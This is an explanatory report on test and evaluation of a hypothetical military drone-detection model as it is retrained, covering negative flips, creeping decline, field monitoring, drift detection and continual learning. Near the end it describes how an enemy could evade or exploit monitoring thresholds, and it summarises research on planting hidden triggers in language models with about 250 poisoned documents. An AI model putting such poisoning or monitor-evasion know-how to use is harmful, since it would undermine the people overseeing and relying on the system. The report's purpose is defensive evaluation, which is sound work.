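The guards will have learned where the detector tends to miss drones. Suppose the old version often missed drones in front of the trees to the north, so one guard always watches the trees. The new version detects drones there but misses some against the hangar lights to the south, where nobody is watching because the detector never used to fail there. The base is now easier to attack, even though average recall has gone up slightly. The effect would fade as the guards adjusted, but they get another version the following month.

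Yan and colleagues at Amazon found negative flips in every update they examined, even when the new model was much better. A negative flip is an input that the old model got right and the new one got wrong. Replacing AlexNet, an early image network, with the far more accurate ResNet-152 still produced negative flips on 3% of images.

Yan and colleagues also divided the rate of negative flips by the rate expected from two models with unrelated errors. For the detector, the expected rate is 0.93 × 0.065, or about 60 flips in 1,000 images. The detector had 40, two-thirds of that number. In their main experiment, retraining the same network with no special measures gave a ratio of 30%, so the detector's developer has room to do better.

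Developers can try to reduce negative flips by training the new model to imitate the old one's outputs, a technique called distillation, but the new model may also copy the old one's mistakes. Yan and colleagues' variant, focal distillation, gives the imitation extra weight on training images that the old model got right. On ImageNet, it cut negative flips from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the new model's error rate rose only from 30.29% to 30.47%. Giving those images more weight without imitation barely helped on ImageNet and made the problem worse on a collection of wildlife photographs.

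Averaging the outputs of a group of networks reduced flips further, to 1.70%. But the group had 187 million parameters instead of 12 million, which is a heavy load for a processor on a camera mast.

Focal distillation holds the new model close to the old one. This is a drawback in defence, because some of the old answers may be wrong after the threat changes. If an enemy starts to fly drones shaped like gulls, the developer should first remove or relabel the images that taught the old model to ignore such shapes.

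*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) reports that negative flips are most likely when an update adds new categories, and that in extreme cases they affect images the old model classified with high confidence. If the developer adds party balloons as a separate category, testers should recheck the detector on ordinary drones, including images that the old model classified with high confidence. The risk to existing categories is a good reason to class such a change as a new task, however small it looks.

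*Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) extends the idea to attacks. An attacker's small alterations to an image can fool the updated model where they failed to fool the old one, even if recall on ordinary images stays the same. If the operational test included drones with camouflage paint, the monthly release test should therefore include images of them, even if every earlier version passed on those images.

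A TEMP could limit negative flips to, say, 3% of drone images. A limit of zero would be a mistake, since the easiest way to meet it is to release the old model again. The testers should also keep a short list of cases that no version may miss, such as a large quadcopter in clear daylight at 200 metres. Before the new version goes live, they should describe the remaining flips to the guards. The testers can do this by giving conditions, such as "weaker against bright lights", without sharing the sealed images.

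### Twelve small declines

A margin of 2 points that seems strict for one release can allow a large loss over many. If each version only has to stay within 2 points of the one before, recall could fall from 0.93 to 0.69 over twelve releases without any version failing its comparison.

The detector must also keep an overall recall of at least 0.90, which would stop this decline at the second release. But the TEMP sets no minimum for night images, where recall could fall from 0.75 to 0.51 while daytime improvements kept overall recall above 0.90.

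The rule permits a loss of up to 24 points, but a loss that large is unlikely. On 1,000 images, a version that is truly 2 points worse has only a 5% chance of passing, and one that is 1 point worse has about a 29% chance. A larger test makes small losses more likely to pass. With 6,670 images, testers can usually establish that a version 1 point worse is less than 2 points worse, so it passes about 88% of the time. Twelve such versions would add up to a loss of 12 points.

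Drug researchers call this bio-creep. It can happen when each new drug only has to be about as good as the last one approved. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated the same process for diagnostic software that its manufacturer keeps updating. They measured sensitivity (recall) and specificity, the share of healthy patients the software correctly clears. To gain approval, a version had to be better on one measure and no more than 5 points worse on the other.

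In one simulation, each proposed version was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the two measures swapped roles from one version to the next. Every step could look like a fair trade, but after two of them both measures were lower. In another, the proposed versions improved for a while and then alternately got worse and better. Feng and colleagues compared several rules for approval:

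| Rule | Final specificity when versions steadily worsen | Final specificity when versions improve, then fall and rise |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the original version | 0.787 | 0.697 |
| Compare with the last approved version | 0.719 | 0.801 |
| Compare with the original version | 0.778 | 0.749 |
| Compare with every approved version | 0.781 | 0.799 |

Comparing each new version with the original, known as a fixed baseline, prevented most of the decline in the first simulation because the allowed margin no longer reset with every release. But in the second simulation, once the software had improved well beyond the original, almost any version passed, including ones much worse than the version in use. An average of 43 versions were approved, compared with fewer than four under the other two comparison rules.

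As a remedy, Feng and colleagues propose comparing each new version with every version approved so far, while limiting the expected number of bad approvals over a set period. This method did well in both simulations but was slower to adopt good updates. When every proposed version brought a large improvement, average specificity over the whole run was 0.753, against 0.770 for comparison with the last version alone.

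It also relies on conditions staying much the same, which an air base can't guarantee. When Feng and colleagues let the relative merits of the versions change over time, their rule finished at 0.632, while keeping the original version finished at 0.772. Versions that looked good on past data were bad by the time they were in use. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) states that safeguards of this kind control errors only if the data come from the same distribution throughout.

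These simulations used made-up manufacturers and included a steady decline to provoke the problem. Real developers usually try to improve their products, but they could cause the same decline unintentionally by switching to cheaper sensors or by repeatedly fitting the model too closely to its training data.

Comparing every version of the detector with all its predecessors would be hard with 1,000 test images, because even an equally good version fails a single comparison three times in ten. Testers could more easily compare each version with just two others, the one that passed the initial operational test and the best so far. The first comparison limits the total loss to 2 points however many releases follow, and the second keeps later improvements from being lost. The testers should make both comparisons for daytime and for nighttime performance.

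The baseline has to be a stored model that still runs, not a stored score, because this year's images may be harder than last year's. That means keeping the old software libraries, and perhaps an old processor, working for years.

### How much do old results count?

Testing on recorded images has limits, so suppose the programme also pays for a field trial, in which the new version detects 88 of 100 drones. (These figures are invented.) That is below the required 0.90, but with only 100 drones, the usual 95% interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.93. A hundred more flights would be expensive, but the programme already has 1,000 results from the old version. The two versions share most of their training images, so ignoring those results would be wasteful.

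Bayesian statistics offers a way to include them. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (2024) describes research for the Pentagon on using Bayesian methods to combine results from contractor, developmental, live-fire and operational tests. The multi-fidelity paper also argues for building one body of evidence from tests of differing realism, because the organisations that run them now struggle to combine their results.

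The calculation starts with a uniform prior, which treats every recall from 0 to 1 as equally likely before any test. In effect, this adds one imaginary detection and one imaginary miss. The old results then count with a weight *w* between 0 and 1, so that a weight of a quarter makes 1,000 old images worth 250 new flights. The estimated recall is

(1 + 88 + 930*w*) / (2 + 100 + 1,000*w*)

| Weight of old results | Estimated recall | Probability that recall is at least 0.90 | Detections out of 100 needed for an estimate of 0.90 |
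|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.873 | 0.21 | 91 |
| A quarter | 0.913 | 0.82 | 84 |
| Full | 0.925 | Over 0.99 | 61 |

*Calculated from the invented results above.*

With the same 88 detections, the new version can fail or pass comfortably, depending on the weight chosen. Any weight above about 0.09 brings the estimate to 0.90. A programme manager who saw the result first could choose 0.1, call it cautious and release the version, while a sceptical evaluator could just as easily choose zero. They therefore have to agree on the weight and write it into the TEMP before the drone flights begin.

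Full weight makes the field trial nearly pointless. The new version could miss 39 of 100 drones and still pass, because the old version's record would outweigh its own. Full weight would be right only if retraining never changed recall and recorded images were as hard as live flights.

The programme can derive a reasonable weight from its own history. Let *s* be the standard error of the old result, here about 0.8 points, and let *t* be the typical change in recall from one version to the next. The old result then predicts the new version's recall with a variance of *s*² + *t*² instead of *s*², so its weight should be about

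*w* = *s*² / (*s*² + *t*²)

A weight of a quarter corresponds to a typical change of 1.4 points. If versions usually differ by more than 2.5 points, the weight drops below 0.09 and the new version fails. After a few months of comparisons and repeated training runs, the testers could estimate *t* fairly well for routine retraining. They would have little evidence for estimating it when the data source is new, and for a new task the old results should probably be given zero weight.

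Replacing the old version's 930 in the formula with the new version's own 935 out of 1,000 would remove any doubt about the difference between versions, but the difference between recorded images and live flights would remain. Live misses may have causes, such as vibration or a dirty lens, that no recorded image contains. A detector with a true recall of 0.93 would find 88 or fewer of 100 drones only about one time in twenty, so the result is weak evidence that live flights are harder than the images, or that the new version is worse. The TEMP could also include a rule that gives the old results no weight if the new ones fall too far below them.

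The plan should also specify whether the recall estimate alone must reach the threshold, or whether testers must also show with a set level of confidence that true recall does. With a quarter weight, the estimate of 0.913 meets the requirement, but there is an 18% chance that true recall is below 0.90. A base that protects expensive aircraft might want 95% confidence, and this evidence provides only 82%.

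### Which claims does a change touch?

Besides recall, the initial operational test produced results on jamming, timing and the behaviour of guards. The testers need a way to decide which of these results the new version has put in doubt.

An assurance case can help with this. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a claim is true. The top-level claim is that the system, when used within its defined scope, will do what its users intend, without unacceptable risk, throughout its life. The programme divides this into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. A separate assurance plan sets out who will do the work and how the programme will maintain the case after fielding.

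Kapusta and colleagues treat retraining as a common kind of modification that the plan has to manage. They also require reassessment at regular intervals, after major changes, and when someone identifies an unforeseen risk, but they leave the methods to each programme. A simple method is to take each difference in the version record, mark the evidence that depends on it, and then mark the claims that rest on that evidence.

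| Claim | Main evidence | After routine retraining | After a change to a smaller processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector finds at least 90% of drones | Recorded images; field trial | Retest | Retest, since compressing the model may change its answers |
| Guards respond to alarms and cover the detector's weak spots | Trial with guards | Check false alarms and negative flips | Check |
| Alarms arrive within two seconds | Timing test | Keep, if the model is the same size | Retest |
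| Alarms get through jamming | Jamming test | Keep | Retest, since new electronics may be more sensitive to interference |
| The test images resemble conditions at the bases | Data card; coverage | Check against recent images | Keep |

*A possible case for the hypothetical detector.*

The evidence for the claim about guards came from guards who knew the old version's weak spots, and the new version has different ones. A programme would overlook this claim most easily, because retraining doesn't change the guards and average recall has hardly moved. Tracing the 40 negative flips to this claim gives the testers a reason to hold the session with guards on days 6 and 7 even when the recorded images look fine.

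A decision to keep an earlier test result should also come with a reason. For example, a timing result might remain valid because the new model has the same number of parameters and runs on the same processor. If the developer later enlarges the network, that reason no longer applies, and readers of the case can see that the timing test is due again.

Besides saving tests, this could reduce duplicate paperwork. Kapusta and colleagues describe how separate safety, cybersecurity and ethics reviews can make developers rerun tests or write slightly different reports for each office. In their framework, the offices can use the same evidence in a single argument. They acknowledge that the process needs more detail before programmes can use it. The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems also recommends assurance case arguments.

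An assurance case accounts only for the connections that people have put into it. If nobody connected the model with the data link, the case will indicate that the results of jamming tests still hold after every retraining. That would be wrong if a new version sent more alarms and filled a data link that jamming had already slowed. The people who draw up the case often want the release to go ahead, so they may not search very hard for connections that would delay it.

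Regular reassessment can reveal links missing from the case. Once a year, the detector's testers could repeat every test in the case, including those that no change was supposed to affect. If the jamming test then failed after twelve releases marked "keep", the testers would know that a link was missing. They could rerun the test on the stored versions to find which release had caused the failure.

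## Monitoring in the field and triggers for retesting

After a version of the drone detector passes its release test and is installed in the cameras, the testers stop flying known targets past it. The programme then has to judge the detector from data the bases send back, most of which isn't labelled with the correct answers. The TEMP must include a monitoring plan, but the Department of Defense leaves the details to each programme. For each signal, the plan should set an alarm threshold and specify who is alerted, how soon, and what they do next. If the plan doesn't specify the response, the programme will have to decide on one during an incident, when people will be reluctant to switch off the detector.

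### Choosing a response

The mildest response is an alert, which prompts an analyst to examine the data while the detector stays in service. A restriction limits reliance on the detector to conditions where the evidence still holds, for instance by posting extra guards at night. Reversion restores the previous version. Retesting and retraining are the slowest responses.

Reverting to the previous version helps only if the new version caused the problem. If recall fell because an enemy bought darker drones, last month's model will probably miss them too. An analyst can check by running the previous version on the recordings of the missed drones. If it finds them, the base should revert. If it misses them, conditions have probably changed, and the base needs more guards now and a retrained model later. This check requires bases to keep the video from around the time of every known miss. The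 Department of Defense already requires testers to document unexpected outcomes in operations.

The plan should also let the duty officer at a base order a reversion, because the programme manager may be hard to reach during an attack at night.

### Silent running and limited release

A programme can catch some problems before it relies on a new version through silent running, in which the old and new versions process the same live video but only the old one raises alarms. Analysts review the disagreements as they do with recorded video, but this test covers current weather and uses the base's own cameras and processors.

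Suppose (with invented figures) that one drone and 900 birds pass each base every week, and the old version raises 18 false alarms a week. If the new version would have raised 36, a week or two of silent running should be enough to detect the increase. But only two drones would pass each base in two weeks, far too few to compare the versions' recall. Silent running also can't show how guards would respond to the new version's alarms, because the guards never hear them.

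Limited release fills that last gap. The programme installs the new version at one of, say, ten bases, waits a week, and then installs it at the others. If the version crashes in the heat or exhausts the guards with false alarms, only one base is affected. The first base should have other defences, such as radar, and varied conditions, because a quiet base, though the easiest choice, would provide the least information.

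A week of silent running and a week of limited release would make each version 14 days older when it reached most bases. Each version would then serve from its 24th to its 54th day, rather than from its 10th to its 40th as in the earlier timetable. An air base facing a fast-changing threat might decide that one week of silent running is enough.

### Comparing new images with old ones

A system's inputs can change even after a careful release. A two-sample test can detect this without labels. It estimates how likely two sets of data would be to differ as much as they do if they came from the same distribution.

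The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test works on one feature at a time, such as brightness. For every brightness level, it compares the share of test images darker than that level with the share of this week's images darker than it. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. If 30% of the test images and 55% of this week's are darker than some level, the statistic is at least 0.25. With 200 images in each set, a statistic above about 0.14 is significant at the 5% level.

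An image has too many pixels to test one by one, so monitoring software first reduces it to a few numbers. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared ways of doing this on two datasets of small images. They added noise, rotated images or removed part of a class, then checked how often each method detected the change. The best method applied a Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test to the classifier's output score for each class.

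| New images available | All shifts detected | Small shifts | Large shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 47% | 14% | 82% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 40% | 96% |
| 10,000 | 79% | 54% | 100% |

A camera can take 10,000 images quickly, so sample size is rarely a problem for the detector. The harder problem is that a statistically significant shift may not affect performance. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on objects photographed from one range of angles and gave it photographs from another. The test detected the shift, but the classifier performed just as well as before. They also found a significant difference between the official training and test sets of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, because the sixes leaned differently.

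Some researchers cited in *Suitability Filter* (2025) argue that monitors should look for harmful shifts, since small ones are unavoidable. To find them, Rabanser and colleagues train a second model to tell new images from old. A person labels the images that this model most confidently classifies as new, and the analyst checks the main model's answers against those labels. In their experiments, this gave a good idea of the harm with one label for every 100 to 1,000 images. For the detector, someone might label the 50 images each week that the second model ranks as most likely to be new.

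A two-sample test can't detect pure concept drift. If an enemy's drones looked exactly like gulls, the images would look normal to the test.

### A false alarm on most days

A test at the 5% level raises a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed. Suppose a base tests 20 features of its images every day. If the features are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

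The analyst would get a false alarm on 64% of days and would soon stop reading the alerts. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests, so each feature is tested at 0.25%. This cuts the chance of a false alarm to 4.9% a day, which is still about 18 false alarms a year. Ten bases together would get one about every two days. Reducing that to about one a year per base would require testing each feature at about 0.014%, which would miss more real shifts.

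Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on a standard income dataset. With no drift, the population stability index, a popular detector that compares histograms, raised an alarm on all 30 days when each day's batch had 50 records, on 12 days with 150 records, and on fewer than two with 200. When Singh gradually raised people's ages by up to 20 years, the KS test detected the change after two days on average, while maximum mean discrepancy, a test that considers all features together, never detected it.

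This was a small study with some odd results. The KS test averaged well under one false alarm in 30 days, although a single test at the 5% level should average 1.5. Its results were identical with and without the Bonferroni correction, which contradicts the study's text. The warning about histograms and small batches is the most useful part, because a coding mistake is unlikely to explain such a large effect.

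An analyst can use a betting e-process, which works like a running bet, instead of running a fresh test every day. A gambler starts with one dollar and bets that the images have changed, at odds that are fair if they haven't. If nothing changes, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, so the analyst can check the balance daily and raise an alarm at $20. With 20 features, the gambler splits the dollar among them. *What Changed?* (2026) tried such a method and reported no false alarms, but about 20% more delay. The data streams were artificial, so the method would probably do worse with real cameras.

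### Counting missed drones

To find out directly whether recall has fallen, the programme has to count hits and misses on real drones. Suppose recall drops from 0.93 to 0.85. For a one-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the usual approximation for the number of encounters is

*n* = [(1.645√(0.93 × 0.07) + 0.842√(0.85 × 0.15)) / (0.93 − 0.85)]² ≈ 81.05

The base therefore needs 82 confirmed encounters. Ten or more misses would trigger the alarm, and the chance of that is about 80% if recall is 0.85 and 6% if it is 0.93. At one encounter a week, collecting the data would take over a year and a half. By then the developer would have released about 19 versions, so the result would be an average over many models and would come too late to remove a bad one.

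A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart shortens the wait by updating a score after each encounter. For the detector, a miss could add 8 points and a detection subtract 1, with a minimum score of 0. These points reflect how much more or less likely each outcome is at a recall of 0.85 than at 0.93. Ignoring the minimum, the score falls by an average of 0.37 points per encounter at a recall of 0.93 and rises by 0.35 at 0.85. Three misses in a row, or four in any twelve encounters, would trigger an alarm set at 24 points.

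With these settings, the chart detects the drop after an average of 46 encounters and raises a false alarm about once every 344. At one encounter a week, detection takes an average of 46 weeks, and false alarms come about six and a half years apart. The analyst shouldn't reset the score at each monthly release, because with only four encounters a month the score would rarely reach 24.

Ten bases that pool their encounters could detect a decline in recall across all of them in about five weeks, though false alarms would then come every eight months. But if recall fell to 0.85 at just one base, pooled recall would drop only from 0.930 to 0.922, so the programme should keep a chart for each base as well as the pooled one.

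Accumulating evidence across observations also helped detect a change in escalator maintenance records. *Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Real-Time Monitoring of Bivariate Event Data* (2025) compared a CUSUM chart with a Shewhart chart, which judges each observation separately. The change was lasting but no single value was extreme, so the CUSUM chart raised an alarm by the 16th observation and the Shewhart chart never did.

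CUSUM charts can also monitor recall. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) reports that a chart tracking a cancer detector's recall had few false alarms and short detection delays. But calculating recall requires knowing which cases were missed. A hospital can learn from later examinations which patients had cancer, while an air base may never learn about a drone that everyone missed.

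*Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026) compared ten detectors that monitor a model's errors, using 16 datasets. Most did worse when the drift was gradual. On one artificial stream with gradual drift, CUSUM took about 2,860 labelled examples to detect a change and missed 60% of changes, but raised a false alarm only once in about 91,000 examples. ADWIN, which compares recent errors with older ones, took 520 examples, missed 40% of changes and raised one false alarm every 9,700 examples. Drones pass an air base so rarely that collecting either number of examples needed to detect a change would take years.

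When Iovine and colleagues used a different kind of model to produce the errors, one detector's average interval between false alarms fell from about 238,000 examples to 1,400. Monthly retraining usually changes a model less than switching to another kind does, but the programme should still recheck its alarm thresholds after a large update.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

The simplest way to estimate recall from the model's own outputs, without waiting for confirmed drones, is to average the model's confidence. If it is 80% confident on average, the analyst expects 80% of its answers to be right. This method fails when the model gives wrong answers with high confidence, as the Air Force's missile-recognition program did.

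A second method, average thresholded confidence, uses labelled images to set a confidence cut-off. If the model was wrong on 7% of them, the analyst picks the cut-off that 7% of them fall below. If 12% of new images fall below the same cut-off, the estimated error rate is 12%. The method works only if the link between confidence and error stays the same.

Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, tested such methods on a coastal radar in China. They trained a detector on one of 71 recordings, made at hourly intervals in different sea states, and estimated its error rate on the other 70. They did this with eight different training recordings. When the task was only to tell targets from clutter, the estimates based on confidence were off by an average of 27 to 32 percentage points, with each level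 of true error weighted equally. The estimates were furthest off when the detector performed worst, and there they made it look better than it was.

Zang and colleagues' own two methods were off by only 3.8 and 2.2 points. They compare the model's outputs with the proportions of targets and clutter in the training data. If 30% of the training examples were targets and targets still make up 30% of the signals, a model that reports only 10% must be missing many of them. The methods are poorly suited to air bases, where the number of drones can rise or fall at any time, so a quiet week could look like a failing detector. Zang and colleagues acknowledge that the methods can also miss errors that leave the proportions unchanged, such as one missed drone for every bird mistaken for a drone.

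Recall is harder to estimate than accuracy. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) examined 197 shifts in photographs and skin images. Existing methods were off by an average of 6.6 points for accuracy and 20.4 for recall. Calibrating each class separately reduced the errors to 5.8 and 15.0. Accuracy is easier to estimate because the most common class dominates it, and for the drone detector that class is empty sky. If a programme's recall is only 3 points above its requirement, an estimate with an error of 15 points is too imprecise to show whether it still meets that requirement.

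The results also vary a lot between datasets. A method called difference of confidences did very well in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) but was off by 31 points on the radar data. Most such methods assume that there is no concept drift, according to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), so they would also miss the drones that look like gulls. The detector's analysts could use these estimates to decide which images to label first, but they should never use a good estimate as a reason to cancel a retest.

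### Flying known targets

The plan needs input tests, which can detect changes in the inputs within days but don't measure recall, and confirmed encounters, which measure recall but take months or years to accumulate. It also needs scheduled flights of known target drones, which measure recall quickly but cost money.

By flying 82 targets in two weeks, testers can answer a question that would otherwise take a year and a half to answer. They also know about every miss, because they know when each drone was in the air. The flights should cover different days, distances and times of night. Two unannounced flights a week would be cheaper still, and would triple the number of encounters and cut the CUSUM chart's average delay from 46 weeks to about 15. Someone at the base has to know about these flights, at least so that the guards don't shoot the targets down.

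But testers can fly only the kinds of drone they know about, so known targets can't replace the other two sources.

### Missing truth, broken links and secrets

In ordinary operations, a base learns about a missed drone only if a guard or another sensor notices it. Suppose 100 drones pass and the detector finds 85. If the guards notice only five of the 15 it missed, the base records 90 encounters and a recall of 85/90, or 0.94. A detector that is failing its requirement appears to have improved. (These figures are invented.)

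Radar can reduce this bias. If it independently picks up 60 drones and the cameras raise alarms for 51 of them, the cameras' recall on those drones is 0.85. The estimate is fair only if the radar doesn't tend to miss the same drones as the cameras. Both may miss very small drones flying low behind buildings.

Communications can also fail, and jamming may cut a base off during the attack from which analysts would have learned the most. Each base should therefore run the monitoring software locally, store the data and send a short summary when it can. Two days without a report should trigger a call to the base, because a broken link can look the same as a quiet week on a dashboard.

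Security classification can also complicate monitoring, because the radar tracks that confirm a missed drone may be secret while the camera network is not. Cleared analysts could do the comparison on the secret network and release only the number of misses. But the developer needs the images to fix the fault, so the programme must either clear some of the developer's staff or recreate the scene with its own drones. The monitoring reports also need protection, because a list of conditions in which the detector fails would help an attacker plan.

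### An enemy who exploits the monitor

An enemy who knows the thresholds can stay below them, for example by moving a few more flights into the night each month. He can also set off alarms on purpose, perhaps by releasing a few dozen party balloons to change the images enough to trigger the input tests. If the base responded by automatically reverting to last month's version, he would have chosen which model he faced. Rabanser and colleagues say that their method does not defend against deliberate attacks.

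The programme should investigate when the inputs change, but revert to the previous version only after confirmed misses or a surge of false alarms that the previous version would have avoided. It should also keep its thresholds secret and vary the times of its target flights.

An enemy could also corrupt the model through field images if the developer uses them for retraining. It might fly harmless drones painted like birds in the hope that a hurried labeller marks them as birds. The Department of Defense requires live-fire testing to include data poisoning and evasion, and the TEMP could make the monitor one of the targets. Testers would then try to hide a real decline in performance from the analysts and to provoke a needless reversion.

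### A trigger table for the detector

The table pools encounters from ten bases. It sets the limit for night flights at 25% because recall, calculated from the original day and night scores, falls below 0.90 when the share is higher.

| Signal | Threshold | Who hears, and how soon | Immediate action | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input tests | Betting balance reaches $20 at any base | Data analyst, next working day | Detector stays in service | Label the 50 strangest images; fly targets if the detector does badly on them |
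| Drones at night | More than 25% of the last 40 encounters | Base commanders and test agency, one day | Extra guards at night | Reweight old results; retrain with more night images |
| False alarms | More than 40 a week at one base, two weeks running | Base commander and programme manager, one day | Revert if the previous version raises far fewer on the same video | Session with guards before the next release |
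| Missed drones | CUSUM score reaches 24 | Base commanders, programme manager and test agency, same day | Run the previous version on the missed drones; revert or add guards | Fly 82 targets |
| Miss of a large quadcopter in clear daylight within 200 metres | One | Duty officer, one hour | Check the camera; revert if the previous version finds the drone, otherwise add guards | Find the cause before the next release |
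| Scheduled target flights, twice a year | Ten or more misses in 82 flights | Base commanders, programme manager and operational test office, same day | Extra guards | Retrain; new operational test |
| Reports from a base | None for 48 hours | Duty officer and data analyst, at once | Call the base; send it no new version | Review the stored data when the link returns |

*All entries are invented; the thresholds for missed drones and target flights come from the calculations above.*

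## Changes that bypass the release test

The release test protects the air bases only if testers receive each new version before the cameras run it. A model that learns in operation bypasses the test because its parameters change on site with no separate release. Testers may also not receive new versions of a language model that a supplier hosts and updates on its own schedule. Monitoring might reveal the damage later, but a TEMP can also address these changes before they cause any.

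### No single version to certify

Suppose the drone detector did learn in operation, adjusting its parameters every night using the alarms that guards had confirmed or rejected that day. (All figures for this variant are invented.) Ten bases would produce 300 versions in a 30-day month. A release test takes seven days, so each version would be seven updates out of date by the time the testers had its result.

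The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) calls test results for a system that keeps learning "only a snapshot". Its example is a driverless vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and then learns to avoid brown surfaces. This might help in a forest, but it could stop the vehicle from entering a ploughed field it needs to cross. The change might be barely perceptible until the vehicle reaches the field.

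The detector would have a similar problem with the guards' feedback. Guards can only confirm or reject alarms that the detector raises, so it would learn a lot from birds it mistook for drones but almost nothing from drones it missed. Over several months, it might raise fewer alarms. Precision would improve and the guards would be pleased, but recall would fall without anyone noticing.

There is still a case for learning in operation. The Department lists failing to use it where it would have helped as a risk, because an enemy can study a system that always behaves the same way. The case is strongest for a system that can't receive new releases, such as an underwater vehicle on a long patrol. It is weaker for an air base with a data link, which can send images to the developer and get a tested version back the next month.

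### Testing the update rule

Although the parameters keep changing, the procedure that changes them can stay fixed. If *θₜ* stands for the parameters after *t* updates and *Dₜ* for the next day's data, then

*θₜ₊₁* = *U*(*θₜ*, *Dₜ*)

where *U* is the update rule. Testers can't score every *θₜ* in advance, but they can test the starting parameters *θ₀* together with *U*.

Testers build a simulated history, a year of dated images with the guards' responses. They let the detector learn from this history in order and score it on separate images after every update. Then they repeat the test with other histories. The order of events matters as well as the content, because a model trained on a month of foggy images in January may end the year with different parameters from one trained on the same images in December.

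The requirement then has to cover histories instead of one model. For example, it could require recall to stay at or above 0.90 throughout the year in at least 99% of histories. To show this with 95% confidence, testers need at least 299 histories with no failures, since 299 is the smallest *n* for which 0.99*ⁿ* ≤ 0.05. Even if a rule meets this standard, a programme with ten bases, each with an independent 1% risk, has almost a 10% chance of at least one failure a year.

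| Simulated year | Histories | Recall below 0.90 at some point | Recall below 0.90 at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weather and traffic | 300 | 2 | 0 |
| No drones at night for three months | 100 | 31 | 4 |
| Guards reject one real alarm in ten | 100 | 15 | 12 |
| Enemy tries to mislead the detector | 100 | 44 | 38 |

*All figures are invented.*

The ordinary years fail the 99% standard because two failures in 300 are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.1%. In the second row, most of the detectors that fell below 0.90 recovered once night drones returned. Scoring them only in December would have missed 27 of the 31 failures, and an enemy who attacked on the first night of the new flights would have faced the detector when it was performing worst.

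The value of simulated histories depends on how well the testers anticipate what a year might contain. If they build all 300 histories from the same few thousand images, the images will appear in different orders but the histories will add little new evidence about the world. The calculation of 299 would then justify less confidence than it appears to.

### Limits on each update

Testers can also limit how much harm an update can do. Let *f₀* be the locked version that passed the release test, *fₜ* the version after *t* updates, and *ε* the share of drones that are negative flips, found by *f₀* but missed by *fₜ*. Then

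*R*(*fₜ*, *P*) ≥ *R*(*f₀*, *P*) − *ε*

With a recall of 0.93 and a requirement of 0.90, *ε* can be at most 0.03. Each base could store some labelled images, check every nightly update against them, and discard any update that newly misses too many drones. The limit should be somewhat stricter than 3% because the images are only a sample. They also have to be separate from the independent test dataset, which would quickly lose its independence if ten bases used it every night.

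The limit applies to the difference from *f₀*, not from yesterday's version, so small losses can't add up from night to night.

On unlabelled images, the base can measure only how often the two versions disagree. Limiting disagreement to 3% of drones still protects recall, but it also means recall at night could rise from 0.75 to at most 0.78, which defeats much of the purpose of letting the detector learn. Larger gains would require paying to have images labelled.

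Limiting how far the parameters can move does not reliably limit how much the model's answers change, because a small change in the parameters can alter many answers and a large one can alter none. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared ways of teaching language models new tasks and found that the change in a model's outputs on the new task predicted how much it forgot better than the change in its parameters did. Their models were very different from a drone detector, but the result supports checking answers instead of parameters.

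### Forgotten skills and poisoned data

A network that learns something new can lose an earlier skill, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The Department of Defense warns that this is more likely if everyday use doesn't cover the full range of situations, because the model may lose the ability to handle rare but important ones. For example, after a quiet summer, the detector might no longer recognize a drone in snow.

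Testers can measure forgetting for each condition by subtracting current recall from the best recall so far. Suppose recall at night starts at 0.75, rises to 0.82 in December and falls to 0.68 by August. Forgetting is then 14 points, although recall is only 7 points below its starting level. The plan should specify which of these figures it limits. A limit based on the best result protects later gains, but it may lead testers to reject a detector for losing a temporary advantage that the base no longer needs.

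A common remedy is replay, in which every update mixes stored images from older conditions with the new ones. The stored images have to be chosen to include rare conditions, because a random sample of last year's images would mostly show clear daylight.

A model that keeps learning can also become worse at learning. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained a network on a long series of tasks, each requiring it to tell two kinds of image apart. Its accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as a simple linear model, even though the later tasks were no harder. A simulation of only a few weeks would miss this kind of decline, so the simulated histories should last at least as long as the base will run the model before replacing it.

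Poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the data that a model learns from. With monthly retraining, an enemy has to get poisoned data past a person who labels images and a team of testers, but with nightly learning the enemy might need only to fool a tired guard. The number of poisoned examples can matter more than their share of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted a hidden trigger in language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at each size, even though the largest model had learned from over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

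That number doesn't carry over to a camera network, but testers should still report how many poisoned images an attack needs, as well as the percentage. They can find this number by adding manipulated images to the simulated histories until the detector starts to miss the enemy's chosen drone. If 40 are enough, the programme could cap how many images each camera contributes and wait a week before using them, to allow time to correct the labels using radar or a second guard. The bases should also keep copies of earlier versions for several months, since someone may discover the poisoning long after it has worked.

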